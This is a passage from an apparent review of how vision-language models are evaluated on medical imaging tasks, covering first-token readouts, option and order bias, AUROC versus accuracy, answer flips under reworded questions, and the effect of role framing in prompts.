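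They recommend adding up the probabilities of the allowed answers before the softmax and treating a median below one half as a warning. Erickson and Salehi don't report this sum, but a failure on that scale is unlikely because their prompt contains only one instruction about the answer and the models nearly always produced a letter.

### One answer from many slices

CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional, and the models read them one slice at a time. The researchers took slices 5 mm apart, up to 48 per scan, and ran the whole readout on each. For MRI sequences and motion, they averaged each option's probability over all slices and chose the option with the highest average. For CT findings, they took the highest probability of "yes" from any slice, because a finding may be visible on only a few slices.

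The rule for combining slices can change the answer. If three slices have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for "yes", the scan is positive under the maximum (0.7) but negative under the average (0.33). Under the maximum rule, one slice without a readable letter also makes the whole scan positive, because its probability of 0.5 counts as "yes".

Taking the maximum probability across slices makes false alarms more likely. With about 48 slices per CT scan, a false "yes" on 4% of slices would produce a false "yes" for 86% of absent findings if the slices erred independently. Neighbouring slices look alike, so their errors will tend to coincide and the true figure would be lower. Averaging can miss a problem that appears on only a few slices. If 6 of 42 MRI slices show severe motion and have a probability of 0.9 for "severe", while the other 36 have 0.05, the average is only 0.17 and the scan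 will probably count as free of motion.

Yang and colleagues compared pooling rules in their own scan tasks and found almost no effect on AUROC (0.68 with the maximum, 0.69 with the average). But the choice of rule can have a much larger effect on the share of scans that count as positive, which AUROC does not measure, because the maximum is never lower than the average.

### Ranking the sequences correctly without ever answering FLAIR

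Erickson and Salehi's central result is that a model can rank cases well and still give bad answers. On the MRI sequences, Qwen3.8-27B had an AUROC of 0.989, close to the maximum of 1, but it answered correctly for only 61.5% of the scans. Of the 400 scans, 100 were FLAIR, but the model never gave that answer. It labelled 84 of them T2 and 16 T1. It also labelled 53 of the 100 T1c scans T1.

The following table shows how this can happen, using invented probabilities for one scan of each type.

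| Actual sequence | T1 | T1c | T2 | FLAIR | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | **0.80** | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | T1 |
| T1c | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | T1 (wrong) |
| T2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | **0.82** | 0.10 | T2 |
| FLAIR | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.35 | T2 (wrong) |

AUROC compares values within a column. The FLAIR scan has the highest value in the FLAIR column (0.35, against at most 0.10 for the others), so the probability of FLAIR separates it perfectly from the other scans. The same holds for the other three columns, so the AUROC is 1.0 for every sequence. The answer, however, is the option with the highest value in a row, and half the answers are wrong. In the last row, for example, the FLAIR scan is labelled T2 because the probability is 0.50 for T2 and 0.35 for FLAIR.

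On chest CT, the same model answered "yes" to 88% of the questions, while only 17% of the findings were present. Its accuracy was 0.277. These three figures determine how the errors were divided, because the true positives, as a share of all answers, equal

(accuracy + prevalence + share of "yes" answers − 1) / 2 = (0.277 + 0.17 + 0.88 − 1) / 2 = 0.16

Dividing by the prevalence gives a sensitivity of about 0.96, and the corresponding specificity is about 0.14. The model caught nearly every finding that was present because it reported most findings whether or not they were there. In the pneumothorax study, other models did the reverse and answered 0 to nearly everything.

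The maximum rule for slices may explain part of the 88%. It can't be the only cause, because Qwen3.8-27B also answered "yes" to 65% of the questions about lines and tubes, where prevalence was 13% and each case was a single image.

Erickson and Salehi blame the rule for choosing an answer in all these cases, because they think the model's probabilities already contained the necessary information. That explanation fits the MRI sequences well, but it overstates how much information the probabilities contained for chest CT, where the AUROC was only 0.668. For lung nodules, the most common finding, it was about 0.43. A better threshold cannot recover information that the ranking does not contain. Motion artefacts are an intermediate case. Qwen3.8-27B called all 436 scans "none or minimal", although 307 had moderate or severe motion, but its AUROC of 0.709 shows that its probabilities contained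 some information about motion.

### Option bias as a constant push

Option bias is a model's preference for a letter, a class name or "yes" that does not come from the image. A simple way to picture it is as a constant that the model adds to an option's score whatever the image shows. For a yes-or-no question:

log-odds of "yes" = evidence from the input + bias

The log-odds are the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so "yes" wins whenever they are above 0. This invented example adds a bias of 3.5 to three images:

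| Finding | Evidence | Probability of "yes" without bias | Probability of "yes" with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | −3 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Absent | −1 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Present | +1 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

All three answers are correct without the bias, but adding it makes every answer "yes". The order of the images doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. This holds exactly for two options and a constant bias. With more options, a constant bias can also change the ranking somewhat.

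The same arithmetic explains why strong evidence hides a bias. If a radiology report states that there is no pleural effusion, the evidence might be −8. Adding 3.5 gives −4.5, a probability of 0.01 for "yes", and the answer is still right. The results on report text fit this account. On chest CT reports, Qwen3.8-27B answered "yes" to 22% of the questions at a prevalence of 20%, with an AUROC of 0.992 and an accuracy of 0.954. (A text classifier had produced the reference labels from the same reports, so these figures partly measure agreement with another program.)

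The bias can persist when the input is text. The device descriptions often left the model to infer whether a device was safe in an MRI scanner, and Qwen3.8-27B answered "unsafe" for 57% of the devices when only a third were. MedGemma seems to have kept some bias even on reports. On the Spanish ones, its AUROC was 0.946, but its accuracy was only 0.756 and its balanced accuracy 0.84, which suggests it answered "yes" too often.

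It is harder to establish whether the bias concerns the option's letter or its name, because FLAIR was always option D in the MRI task and the study did not test other orders. Qwen3.8-27B may have been biased against the letter D or the name "FLAIR". It may also have confused FLAIR with T2, which looks similar, and that would explain the errors without any option bias. Gemma 4 was given the same letters in the same order and answered FLAIR for 56.5% of the scans, so a bias against D is not common to all models. MedGemma answered T1c for 99.8% of the scans, but its ranking was also at chance (AUROC 0.495), so the problem went beyond the choice of answer.

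*Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence for two of these sources, using satellite photographs of ten kinds of land. Position affected Qwen3-VL-4B, which gave too much probability to classes near the top of the list. When Zhang rotated the list and averaged the results, the share of pastures the model recognised rose from 30% to 51%, but the share of annual crops fell from 55% to 36%.

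To check for a preference for certain class names, Zhang asked about each class separately, with "yes" and "no" as the only answers, so neither letters nor list positions could matter. Zhang then scaled the ten scores to add up to 1. With plain grey squares as input, Qwen3-VL-2B gave "brushland" an average score of 0.50. On real photographs the average was 0.26, although about 12% of them showed brushland. A blank image doesn't always expose the relevant bias, though. Qwen3-VL-8B gave "lake or sea" 0.80 on the grey squares, but when it misclassified real photographs, it mostly chose other classes.

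In medical questions, these preferences vary in size. *JMed48k* compared how often models chose each letter or number with how often it appeared in the answer key, using 185 exam questions that require the image. The medically tuned Hulu-Med 7B chose the label "1" too often by 12 percentage points, and a larger version chose D too often by 9 points. Those shifts are much smaller than the ones Erickson and Salehi found, and they explain little of the 30-point gap in accuracy between medically tuned and commercial models.

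### The same backbone with a decision head

A model's head is the final stage, which turns its internal vectors into an answer, and the rest is the backbone. A generative head scores every token in the vocabulary, while a decision head scores only the options in the question. *MedJev* (2026) describes one decision-head design for medical images, which places a learned marker after each candidate answer and another at the end of the prompt. It uses only the language model's vectors at these markers to score the candidates, so the model doesn't have to generate a letter and no one has to parse it. Training on questions with known answers teaches the model to give the correct candidate the highest score.

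Clef also returns one probability per option, and its backbone was initialized from the weights of Qwen3.8-27B. On the MRI sequences, it ranked the scans about as well as Qwen3.8-27B (AUROC 0.992), but it got 88.8% of them right, compared with 61.5% for Qwen, including 90 of the 100 FLAIR scans. Its probabilities were too low for that accuracy, so its calibration error was higher than Qwen's (0.35 against 0.17).

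The results on the yes-or-no tasks are more mixed. In this table, the sensitivities and specificities come from the formula above, and the rows for a program that always answers "no" come from the prevalence.

| Task | Model | AUROC | "Yes" answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT (17% present) | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.668 | 88% | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.277 | 0.436 |
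| | Clef | 0.749 | 19% | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.778 | 0.072 |
| | Always "no" | 0.500 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | |
| Lines and tubes (13% present) | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.766 | 65% | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| | Clef | 0.812 | 3% | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.871 | 0.025 |
| | Always "no" | 0.500 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | |

On lines and tubes, Clef had the opposite bias to Qwen3.8-27B. It answered "no" to 97% of the questions and missed about nine in ten of the labels that were present. It never answered "yes" for the five rarest labels. Its accuracy was the same as that of the program that always answers "no". Its balanced accuracy, averaged over the 11 labels, was 0.55, compared with 0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B.

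Clef had the lowest calibration error on this task, 0.025, but a low calibration error doesn't make the answers useful. A program that always answered "no" with a stated probability of 0.87 would have a calibration error of about 0. Clef ranked cases better than that program would, so setting a separate threshold for each label could make its probabilities more useful.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the head, because Clef had extra training and the researchers ran it on the image tasks with different software and in a more heavily compressed form than Qwen3.8-27B. Yang and colleagues also found that five of 16 significant advantages of decision models over their backbones disappeared or reversed after correction for option bias.

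A decision head isn't necessarily faster either. On tasks with one question per input, Qwen3.8-27B took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds per request and Clef took 0.31 to 0.40. But Clef was 2.9 times faster on the chest CT reports because it answered all 18 questions in one pass.

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) offer further evidence that printed answers can leave out information a model has computed. Without changing the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict the correct option from the internal vector at the last token of the prompt. Across three sets of medical image questions, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma answered 57% correctly when prompted, while the regression got 79% right. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 69% and 82%. The gap between the two sizes was therefore 12 points with prompting and less than 3 with the regression.

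The regression learned from up to 1,000 labelled examples, so this is not a zero-shot result. Some of the gain may come from learning which answers are common in each question set rather than from information in the image.

### Whether the first token matches the written answer

Researchers were reading first-token probabilities before today's chat models existed. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), the method suited early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were often impossible to interpret. Developers later trained models to reply in conversational prose, which may begin with "Sure" or a refusal, so the first token became a less reliable indicator of the answer.

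The best-known measurements come from text-only models that are now outdated. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) asked models for a single letter on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its full reply. The two differed on 51.4% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. For three models from Mistral, the figure ranged from 9.0% to 15.1%.

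The mismatch also affected scores. The smallest Llama 2 model got 41.0% of questions right when graded on its written answers but 34.9% when graded on its first token. It also refused every question in a section on moral scenarios. The first-token method still recorded an answer to each one, because it picks the most likely letter even when the model is about to decline. Reading only one token could hide a refusal in the same way when a model is asked about a medical image.

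Wang and colleagues also found that an example in the prompt could bias the first token toward the example's letter. When the prompt showed the answer format with a dummy question and "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time on opinion questions. When the prompt instead gave an instruction to start with a single letter and no example, the figure was 32%. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

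*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways the first token can mislead. The most likely first token may not be an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may match an option letter without being the model's answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token readout would record as A.

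The researchers also measured how often the most likely token was a valid letter. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, this happened for only 9.5% of questions. Choosing the most probable valid letter still gave the right answer 63.1% of the time, so the letters' relative probabilities carried information even when the most likely token was something else. When the researchers began the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the most likely token was a valid letter for 99.3% of questions, and accuracy rose to 68.4%. This worked less well for Microsoft's Phi-4, whose share of valid letters rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

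The models Erickson and Salehi tested started their answers with a letter much more often, and Gemma 4 and MedGemma did so in more than 99% of requests. But the study did not collect full written answers to the same questions, so it could not measure how often the first letter disagreed with the written answer. Even when the right token is read, the model might have chosen a different option after writing out its reasoning.

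A medical test by Modi and Raval, which Zhang describes, shows how much accuracy can depend on the readout. In one version, the model scored the text of each option separately. In the other, it saw all the options together, and the researchers read the probability of each option's label. Accuracy rose from 0.643 to 0.954 with the same model weights, although the two versions differed in several respects. Always choosing the shortest option would have scored 0.899.

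## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Most of the scores so far come from a single wording of the question. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (April 2026), Oliver McLaughlin and colleagues asked six versions of the same question about every image, each with and without "Answer in one word" added.

They tested four open models, pairing each general-purpose model with a medically tuned one: Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, and LLaVA 1.6 with LLaVA-Med 1.5. The four tasks were to detect brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest radiographs, melanoma on magnified skin images, and invasive ductal carcinoma (a breast cancer) on microscope images of tissue. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.1 judged 19,200 replies, all generated at temperature 0.

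This table shows the percentage of correct answers for pneumonia with the one-word instruction, and the percentage of refusals in brackets where there were any.

| Question | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia B) No pneumonia | 56 (6) | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| A) No pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 52 (1) | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 51 (10) | 68 | 50 | 50 |
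| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 15 (84) | 72 (1) | 64 | 50 |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 41 (45) | 76 | 55 | 50 |

MedGemma went from 56% to 75% correct when the two options swapped places. Gemma nearly always answered when given two options, but it refused 84% of the time when asked directly whether the image contained pneumonia. With 100 images per cell, differences of a few points could be chance, but these two are far too large for that.

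LLaVA-Med's accuracy was 50% on every question, even though all its answers changed between the two question formats. On a balanced set, a model that always answers "no" has an F1 score of 0, and one that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.67. LLaVA-Med scored 0 on both two-option questions and 0.67 on the other four, so it called all 100 images free of pneumonia in the first format and all 100 diseased in the second. Its answers did not distinguish diseased images from healthy ones in either format.

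### Swapping the two options

The same arithmetic gives MedGemma's true and false positives for each order of the options. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of true positives. With pneumonia as option A, MedGemma made 44 errors and had an F1 of 0.21, which gives 6 true positives and no false positives. With pneumonia as option B, it had 25 true positives and again no false positives. The next table applies this calculation to all four tasks.

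| Task | Images called positive: disease is option A | Disease is option B | Correct: disease is option A | Disease is option B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | about 50 | about 70 | 90% | 78% |
| Pneumonia | 6 | 25 | 56% | 75% |
| Skin cancer | 15 | 26 | 61% | 62% |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 30 | 50% | 52% |

MedGemma reported disease more often on every task when disease was option B. This fits a bias towards B or towards whichever option comes second, but the two can't be separated in this study. The extra positives raised the pneumonia score because MedGemma was missing most cases. They lowered the brain tumour score because it was already finding the tumours, so most of the extra positives were false alarms. The better-scoring order therefore depends on the errors a model already makes.

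McLaughlin and colleagues report that small prompt changes shift accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, but their detailed results include larger shifts. On brain tumours, one such change raised LLaVA's accuracy from 60% to 85% and LLaVA-Med's from 51% to 77%.

Larger models vary widely in how sensitive they are to the order in which a prompt names the possible diagnoses. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, used brain scans from 90 patients. Half had a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, which spreads there from another cancer. The models had to name one of the two or reply "UNSURE". The researchers either swapped the order of the diagnoses or reworded the prompt, and counted how many patients the models' answer changed for. The first figure in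 each cell is for T1 scans with contrast agent and the second is for T2 scans.

| Model | Diagnoses swapped | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6%, 11% | 6%, 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7%, 11% | 3%, 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14%, 17% | 9%, 6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 59%, 68% | 19%, 28% |

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, swapping the names changed the answers about as much as rewording the prompt did. The 6% figure represents only five patients. MedGemma-27B changed its answer more than half the time, which is more often than random guessing between two answers would produce. This suggests that its diagnosis largely followed the order of the names. On T2 scans, the swap turned 56% of MedGemma-27B's correct diagnoses into wrong or unsure ones.

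The effect also depends on how hard the task is. Zhang found that reversing the option list changed as few as 3.5% of answers when a model identified pet breeds, but 30 to 45% on MMMU, a set of difficult exam questions with images. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the first option more strongly as bird identification became harder. Both results fit the additive model of bias from the previous section, in which a constant bias has the most effect when the evidence is weak.

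In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording the question about a mammogram changed 5 to 20% of answers, while shuffling the options and adding filler options changed 48 to 92%. Most of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. The fillers also made the question longer, so order alone doesn't explain the whole difference.

### What "Answer in one word" changes

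For some models, the instruction to answer in one word mattered more than the choice of question. These percentages are averages over the four tasks and six questions, calculated from the results that McLaughlin and colleagues give for each prompt. (Their own summary has a larger rise for MedGemma, from 36% to 68% correct, which the detailed results don't reproduce.)

| Model | Correct: without | With | Refused: without | With | Correct among answered: without | With |
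|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 47 | 45 | 13 | 22 | 54 | 57 |
| MedGemma | 44 | 64 | 36 | 0 | 68 | 64 |
| LLaVA | 17 | 57 | 72 | 0 | 59 | 57 |
| LLaVA-Med | 47 | 52 | 11 | 0 | 53 | 52 |

MedGemma and LLaVA gained 20 and 40 points of accuracy, respectively, because they stopped refusing to answer. The share of answered questions they got right fell slightly, so they did not get better at reading images. With the instruction, LLaVA answered 72 more questions per hundred and got about 40 more right. That makes about 56% of the additional answers correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the scoring counts refusals as errors, a short format can raise a model's score just by making it guess.

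The instruction can also increase refusals. When asked directly about pneumonia without it, Gemma refused none of the 100 images and called them all positive. With the instruction, it refused 84. MedGemma, by contrast, refused all 100 without the instruction and only one with it. A single hedging word would have counted as a refusal, which may explain Gemma's result.

### Diagnoses from free descriptions

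Short answers might also hide knowledge that a longer reply would reveal. To test this, the researchers had each model describe the image in detail, then gave only the description to GPT-5.1, which decided whether the disease was present. GPT-5.1 always gave an answer.

Gemma had the largest reported gains, with its F1 rising from 42% to 65% for skin cancer and from 54% to 65% for pneumonia. But the starting figures count refusals as errors. On only the images Gemma classified, its starting F1 was 71% for skin cancer and 76% for pneumonia. A program that called every image positive would score 67%. The descriptions seem to have reduced refusals more than they improved diagnosis.

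MedGemma allows a cleaner comparison because it hardly ever refused one-word questions. Its accuracy on pneumonia was 70% with either method. For skin cancer, its F1 rose from 60% to 67% while its accuracy fell from 58% to 55%, as would be expected if it called more images positive. On the breast tissue images, every model stayed near chance. These results give little reason to think that the one-word format suppressed correct diagnoses.

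The researchers also checked whether the problem begins in the vectors that each vision encoder produces. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The average score for images with and without disease was 0.10 for brain tumours and 0.026 for chest radiographs. These scores match the order of difficulty, but a classifier trained on the vectors may still separate groups that overlap by this measure.

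### Measuring changed answers with PSF-Med

The six questions in that study differ in format as well as wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) varied only the wording in *PSF-Med*. They collected 26,850 questions about chest radiographs from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and GPT-4 wrote five or six new versions of each. GPT-5-mini then compared each new version with the original and kept it only if both would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest radiograph. This rule excludes changing "Is there a pneumothorax?" to "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?", because a consistent reader would give the two questions opposite answers.

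The filter left 92,856 pairs, or about 3.5 per question. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict as GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs, so perhaps one pair in twelve is debatable.

There are two ways to calculate a flip rate from such pairs. The pairwise rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives different answers. The question-level rate is the share of questions for which at least one new version changes the answer, and it grows with the number of versions. If each version flips the answer independently with probability p, then for n versions:

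question-level flip rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For MedGemma-4B on the American images, the paper gives a pairwise flip rate of 4.8%. From this, the formula predicts question-level rates of 14%, 18% and 22% for three, four and five versions. The measured rates were a little lower, at 12%, 15% and 18%, because flips tend to fall on the same questions. The same model can have a flip rate of 5% when measured by pair, or 18% when measured by question with five versions.

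Some kinds of rewording also changed more answers than others. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6 to 8% of answers, and rearranging the sentence changed 10 to 15%. Rewordings that the paper calls negation-adjacent, such as "Is there any sign of X?" in place of "Is there X?", changed the most, 25 to 35%.

That last category is hard to interpret because the paper's figures for it conflict. The paper reports that the filter rejected 93.3% of negation rewordings and that 16,714 passed. Both figures can be right only if GPT-4 wrote about 249,000 negation rewordings, but it wrote at most about 161,000 rewordings of all kinds. Some pairs in the category may therefore differ in meaning, which would make a changed answer correct.

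### Low flip rates and one-sided answers

SAIL Lab, the researchers' group at the University of New Haven, maintains a public leaderboard for PSF-Med. In August 2026 it tested newer models on the 500 hardest yes-or-no questions from each dataset, meaning those on which earlier models flipped most often. The flip rates are therefore higher than a random sample of questions would give. The next table shows pairwise flip rates on the American images (MIMIC-CXR) from SAIL Lab's results file (2026), with balanced accuracy calculated from the other figures. The right answer was "yes" for about 59% of the questions.

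| Model | Flip rate | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.2% | 89% | 62% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.9% | 49% | 67% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 7.9% | 69% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.9% | 72% | 71% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 9.3% | 58% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 59% | 68% | 67% |
| Always "yes" | 0% | 100% | 59% | 50% |

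Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most reliable model in the table in the first two senses, because it has the lowest flip rate and software could read all its answers. But its accuracy was only three points above that of a program that always answers "yes". It answered "yes" to 89% of the questions, and it was correct on about 94% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 17% of those whose answer was "no".

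A model that nearly always gives the same answer will rarely flip, even if it answers at random. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered "yes" at random 89% of the time, two of its answers would have differed 19% of the time (2 × 0.89 × 0.11). For GPT-5-mini, which answered "yes" 59% of the time, the figure is 48%. The actual flip rate is 27% of this chance rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23% for GPT-5-mini, so by this comparison GPT-5-mini is slightly more stable, even though it has the highest flip rate in the table.

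Because of this problem, SAIL Lab leaves a result out of a model's average if the model answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. This rule excluded MedGemma-1.5-4B's flip rate of 0.8% on the Vietnamese images, but it does not exclude results from a model that answered "yes" to 89% of the questions.

Some of the flips also have nothing to do with wording. When the lab sent GPT-5-mini the same questions and images again, 7.5% of its answers changed, so a flip rate of 11.2% is not far above what identical questions would produce. The lab did not repeat the questions for the other models in the table, so it is unknown how much of their flip rates comes from ordinary variation between runs.

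The figures have changed a lot since the April version of the paper, which reported a flip rate of 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MIMIC-CXR. The lab has reselected the 500 questions and corrected scripts that had set every reference answer to "yes". GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the Spanish images rose from 5.6% to 80.4%.

### Why answers near the boundary flip

The wording adds one more term to the sum from the previous section, which gives a "yes" whenever it is above 0:

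log-odds of "yes" = evidence from the image + bias + effect of the wording

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that rewording a question moved MedGemma-4B's log-odds by 1.63 on average and flipped 14.6% of its answers. This table lowers the log-odds of four invented answers by 1.63.

| Probability of "yes" before | After | Answer |
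|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.79 | Stays "yes" |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | Flips to "no" |
| 0.55 | 0.19 | Flips to "no" |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | Stays "no" |

A shift of this size, in either direction, can flip an answer only if its probability of "yes" is between 0.16 and 0.84. The first answer loses 16 percentage points of probability, but the model still prints the same character. A strongly biased model seems stable for the same reason, because its bias keeps most of its answers far from the boundary, whatever the image shows.

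If this account is right, the model's answer probabilities for a single wording should show which answers are likely to flip when the question is reworded. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested this on 861 questions about Spanish radiographs. They used a version of MedGemma-4B they had trained to answer more consistently, but 114 of its answers still flipped under at least one rewording. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally probable, separated the flipping answers from the stable ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Excluding rewordings that arguably changed the question's meaning made almost no difference.

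Before that training, MedGemma-4B flipped its answer on 74% of the same questions, although 79% of its original answers were right. So answers can be mostly correct and still lie close to the boundary.

Different models mostly don't flip on the same questions. In *PSF-Med*, the average correlation between models was only 0.07. If the flips simply came from ambiguous images, on which a radiologist would waver too, the models should flip on the same questions.

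Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-4B tended to answer formal questions ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") more cautiously than casual ones ("Does this show a big heart?"). They traced part of this to one feature inside the model that is active for formal language. When they removed the change in that feature, 23 of the 158 answers that had flipped with the wording returned to the original. The tendency has exceptions. In one of the paper's own examples, the model answered "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?"

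### Words that change what counts as "yes"

Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the threshold for a positive answer, but some wording is meant to change it. In the pneumothorax prompt discussed earlier, the model was told to answer 1 if the finding was "present or strongly suspected". *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, with an instruction to answer "no" when the image is indeterminate. A model that followed both instructions perfectly could correctly give opposite answers about the same doubtful radiograph.

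*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening, points out that prompts in general define what counts as positive and what the model should contrast it with, so not every effect of wording is a sign of fragility.

"Normal" and "abnormal" are examples. The true and false positives below come from MedGemma's pneumonia results, by the same calculation as before.

| Question | Positive among 50 with pneumonia | Positive among 50 without |
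|---|---|---|
| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 22 | 0 |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 27 | 1 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 31 | 13 |
| Is this image normal? ("no" counts as positive) | 33 or 34 | 13 or 14 |

Asking whether the image was abnormal, instead of whether it contained pneumonia, led to nine more cases being detected and 13 more false alarms. McLaughlin and colleagues treat the questions as equivalent, which is reasonable in their test because the images without pneumonia came from patients with no recorded findings. In a hospital, a radiograph can show a pleural effusion but no pneumonia, so the two questions can have different correct answers.

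A similar trade-off appears in *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, which tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. With a minimal prompt, its sensitivity was 0.45 and its specificity 0.84. A longer prompt with background information raised sensitivity to 0.62 but lowered specificity to 0.70. Balanced accuracy hardly changed (0.65 and 0.66), so the longer prompt mainly made the model more likely to report disease. Comparing the two prompts on sensitivity alone would therefore overstate the improvement.

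Wording can also change how a model ranks images, as well as move the boundary. *How Does Diverse Interpretability of Textual Prompts Impact Medical Vision-Language Zero-Shot Tasks?* (Wang, Liu and Arcucci, 2024) tested three chest X-ray models of an earlier kind, which score how well an image matches a piece of text and don't write answers. When the disease descriptions differed in style from a model's training text, AUROC fell by 10% on average. For one model, MedKLIP, a plain-English description lowered it by 18%. Shifting every score equally would have left the AUROC unchanged, so the new wording must have changed how the models ranked the images.

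## Role framing and clinical context in the prompt

Many medical prompts begin by assigning the model a role. The pneumothorax prompt gave the models the role of a radiology assistant. *CheXpercept* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-ray questions, includes "You are an expert radiologist" in the prompt for every model and requires the number of an option as the answer. Some prompts also include text about the patient, which, unlike a role, may contain information about the right answer.

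### What a role could change

A role line could raise a model's score in three ways. The model might use more of the information in the image and so better distinguish diseased images from healthy ones. It might simply answer "yes" more often. Or it might refuse less often. The invented results below, for 100 images with a finding and 100 without, show how to tell these effects apart. Sensitivity and specificity cover only the questions the model answered.

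| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Refused | Correct among all | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.63 | 0.88 | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Role improves perception | 0.75 | 0.94 | 20% | 68% | 84% |
| Role shifts the threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| Role stops refusals | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0% | 70% | 70% |

As with the diabetic eye screening prompts, sensitivity alone doesn't show whether perception improved or the threshold shifted. The largest rise in overall accuracy comes from guesses on the 40 images the model previously refused.

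Searches of the preprint literature found no study that varied only the role given in the prompt while asking for one-character answers about medical images. *CheXpercept* gives every model the same role, so its scores cannot show the role's effect. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* used lines such as "You are a careful radiologist" only in its prompts for GPT-5.1, which judged the written descriptions.

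The closest test is in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), which compared its standard one-word question with a version framed for a radiologist. The researchers blacked out the region that showed the finding and measured the share of correct answers that changed. With the radiologist framing, that share went from 29.8% to 28.2% for Gemma-4-26B, from 17.5% to 22.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 33.5% to 36.9% for MedGemma-1.5-4B. The differences were small and went in both directions, so they are little evidence that the framing made the models rely more on the right part of the image. On a sample of 200 questions, no language model in the study exceeded a balanced accuracy of 62% under any of three phrasings.

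The typical design described earlier also gives reason to doubt that a role improves perception. The vision encoder processes the image without taking the prompt as input, so a role line can't add detail to the visual tokens, although it could change how the language model uses them.

Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, gave models personas with poor eyesight and showed them everyday photographs. When Chen blurred the photographs to match 20/165 eyesight, Gemini 3.8 Flash named 61% of the objects and people named 59%. When the photographs were sharp and only the persona specified that eyesight, Gemini named 98 to 99%. Describing poor eyesight in the persona had no effect on recognition in any of the 14 models.

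Chen's personas did change the answers when they contained a number the model could use. In a reading test, the prompt stated the print size and the persona's score on a letter chart. Gemini stopped reading within one chart line of the stated score for 50 of 56 personas, even though many of the real readers Chen based them on had stopped at a different size.

### AdversarialAnatomyBench

Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, tested a medical role in the prompt as part of AdversarialAnatomyBench, a benchmark of unusual anatomy. Half of its 200 images, which come from seven kinds of imaging, show a rare variant, such as a sixth finger or two kidneys fused into one. The other half show ordinary anatomy for comparison. The 34 questions ask for simple facts, such as the number of fingers or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. A model that ignores the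 image and gives the textbook answer will do well on the ordinary images and fail on the rare variants.

The researchers tested 25 models, most of them released in 2025. Three medical students answered the same questions. The averages in the last row come from the paper's results for each model.

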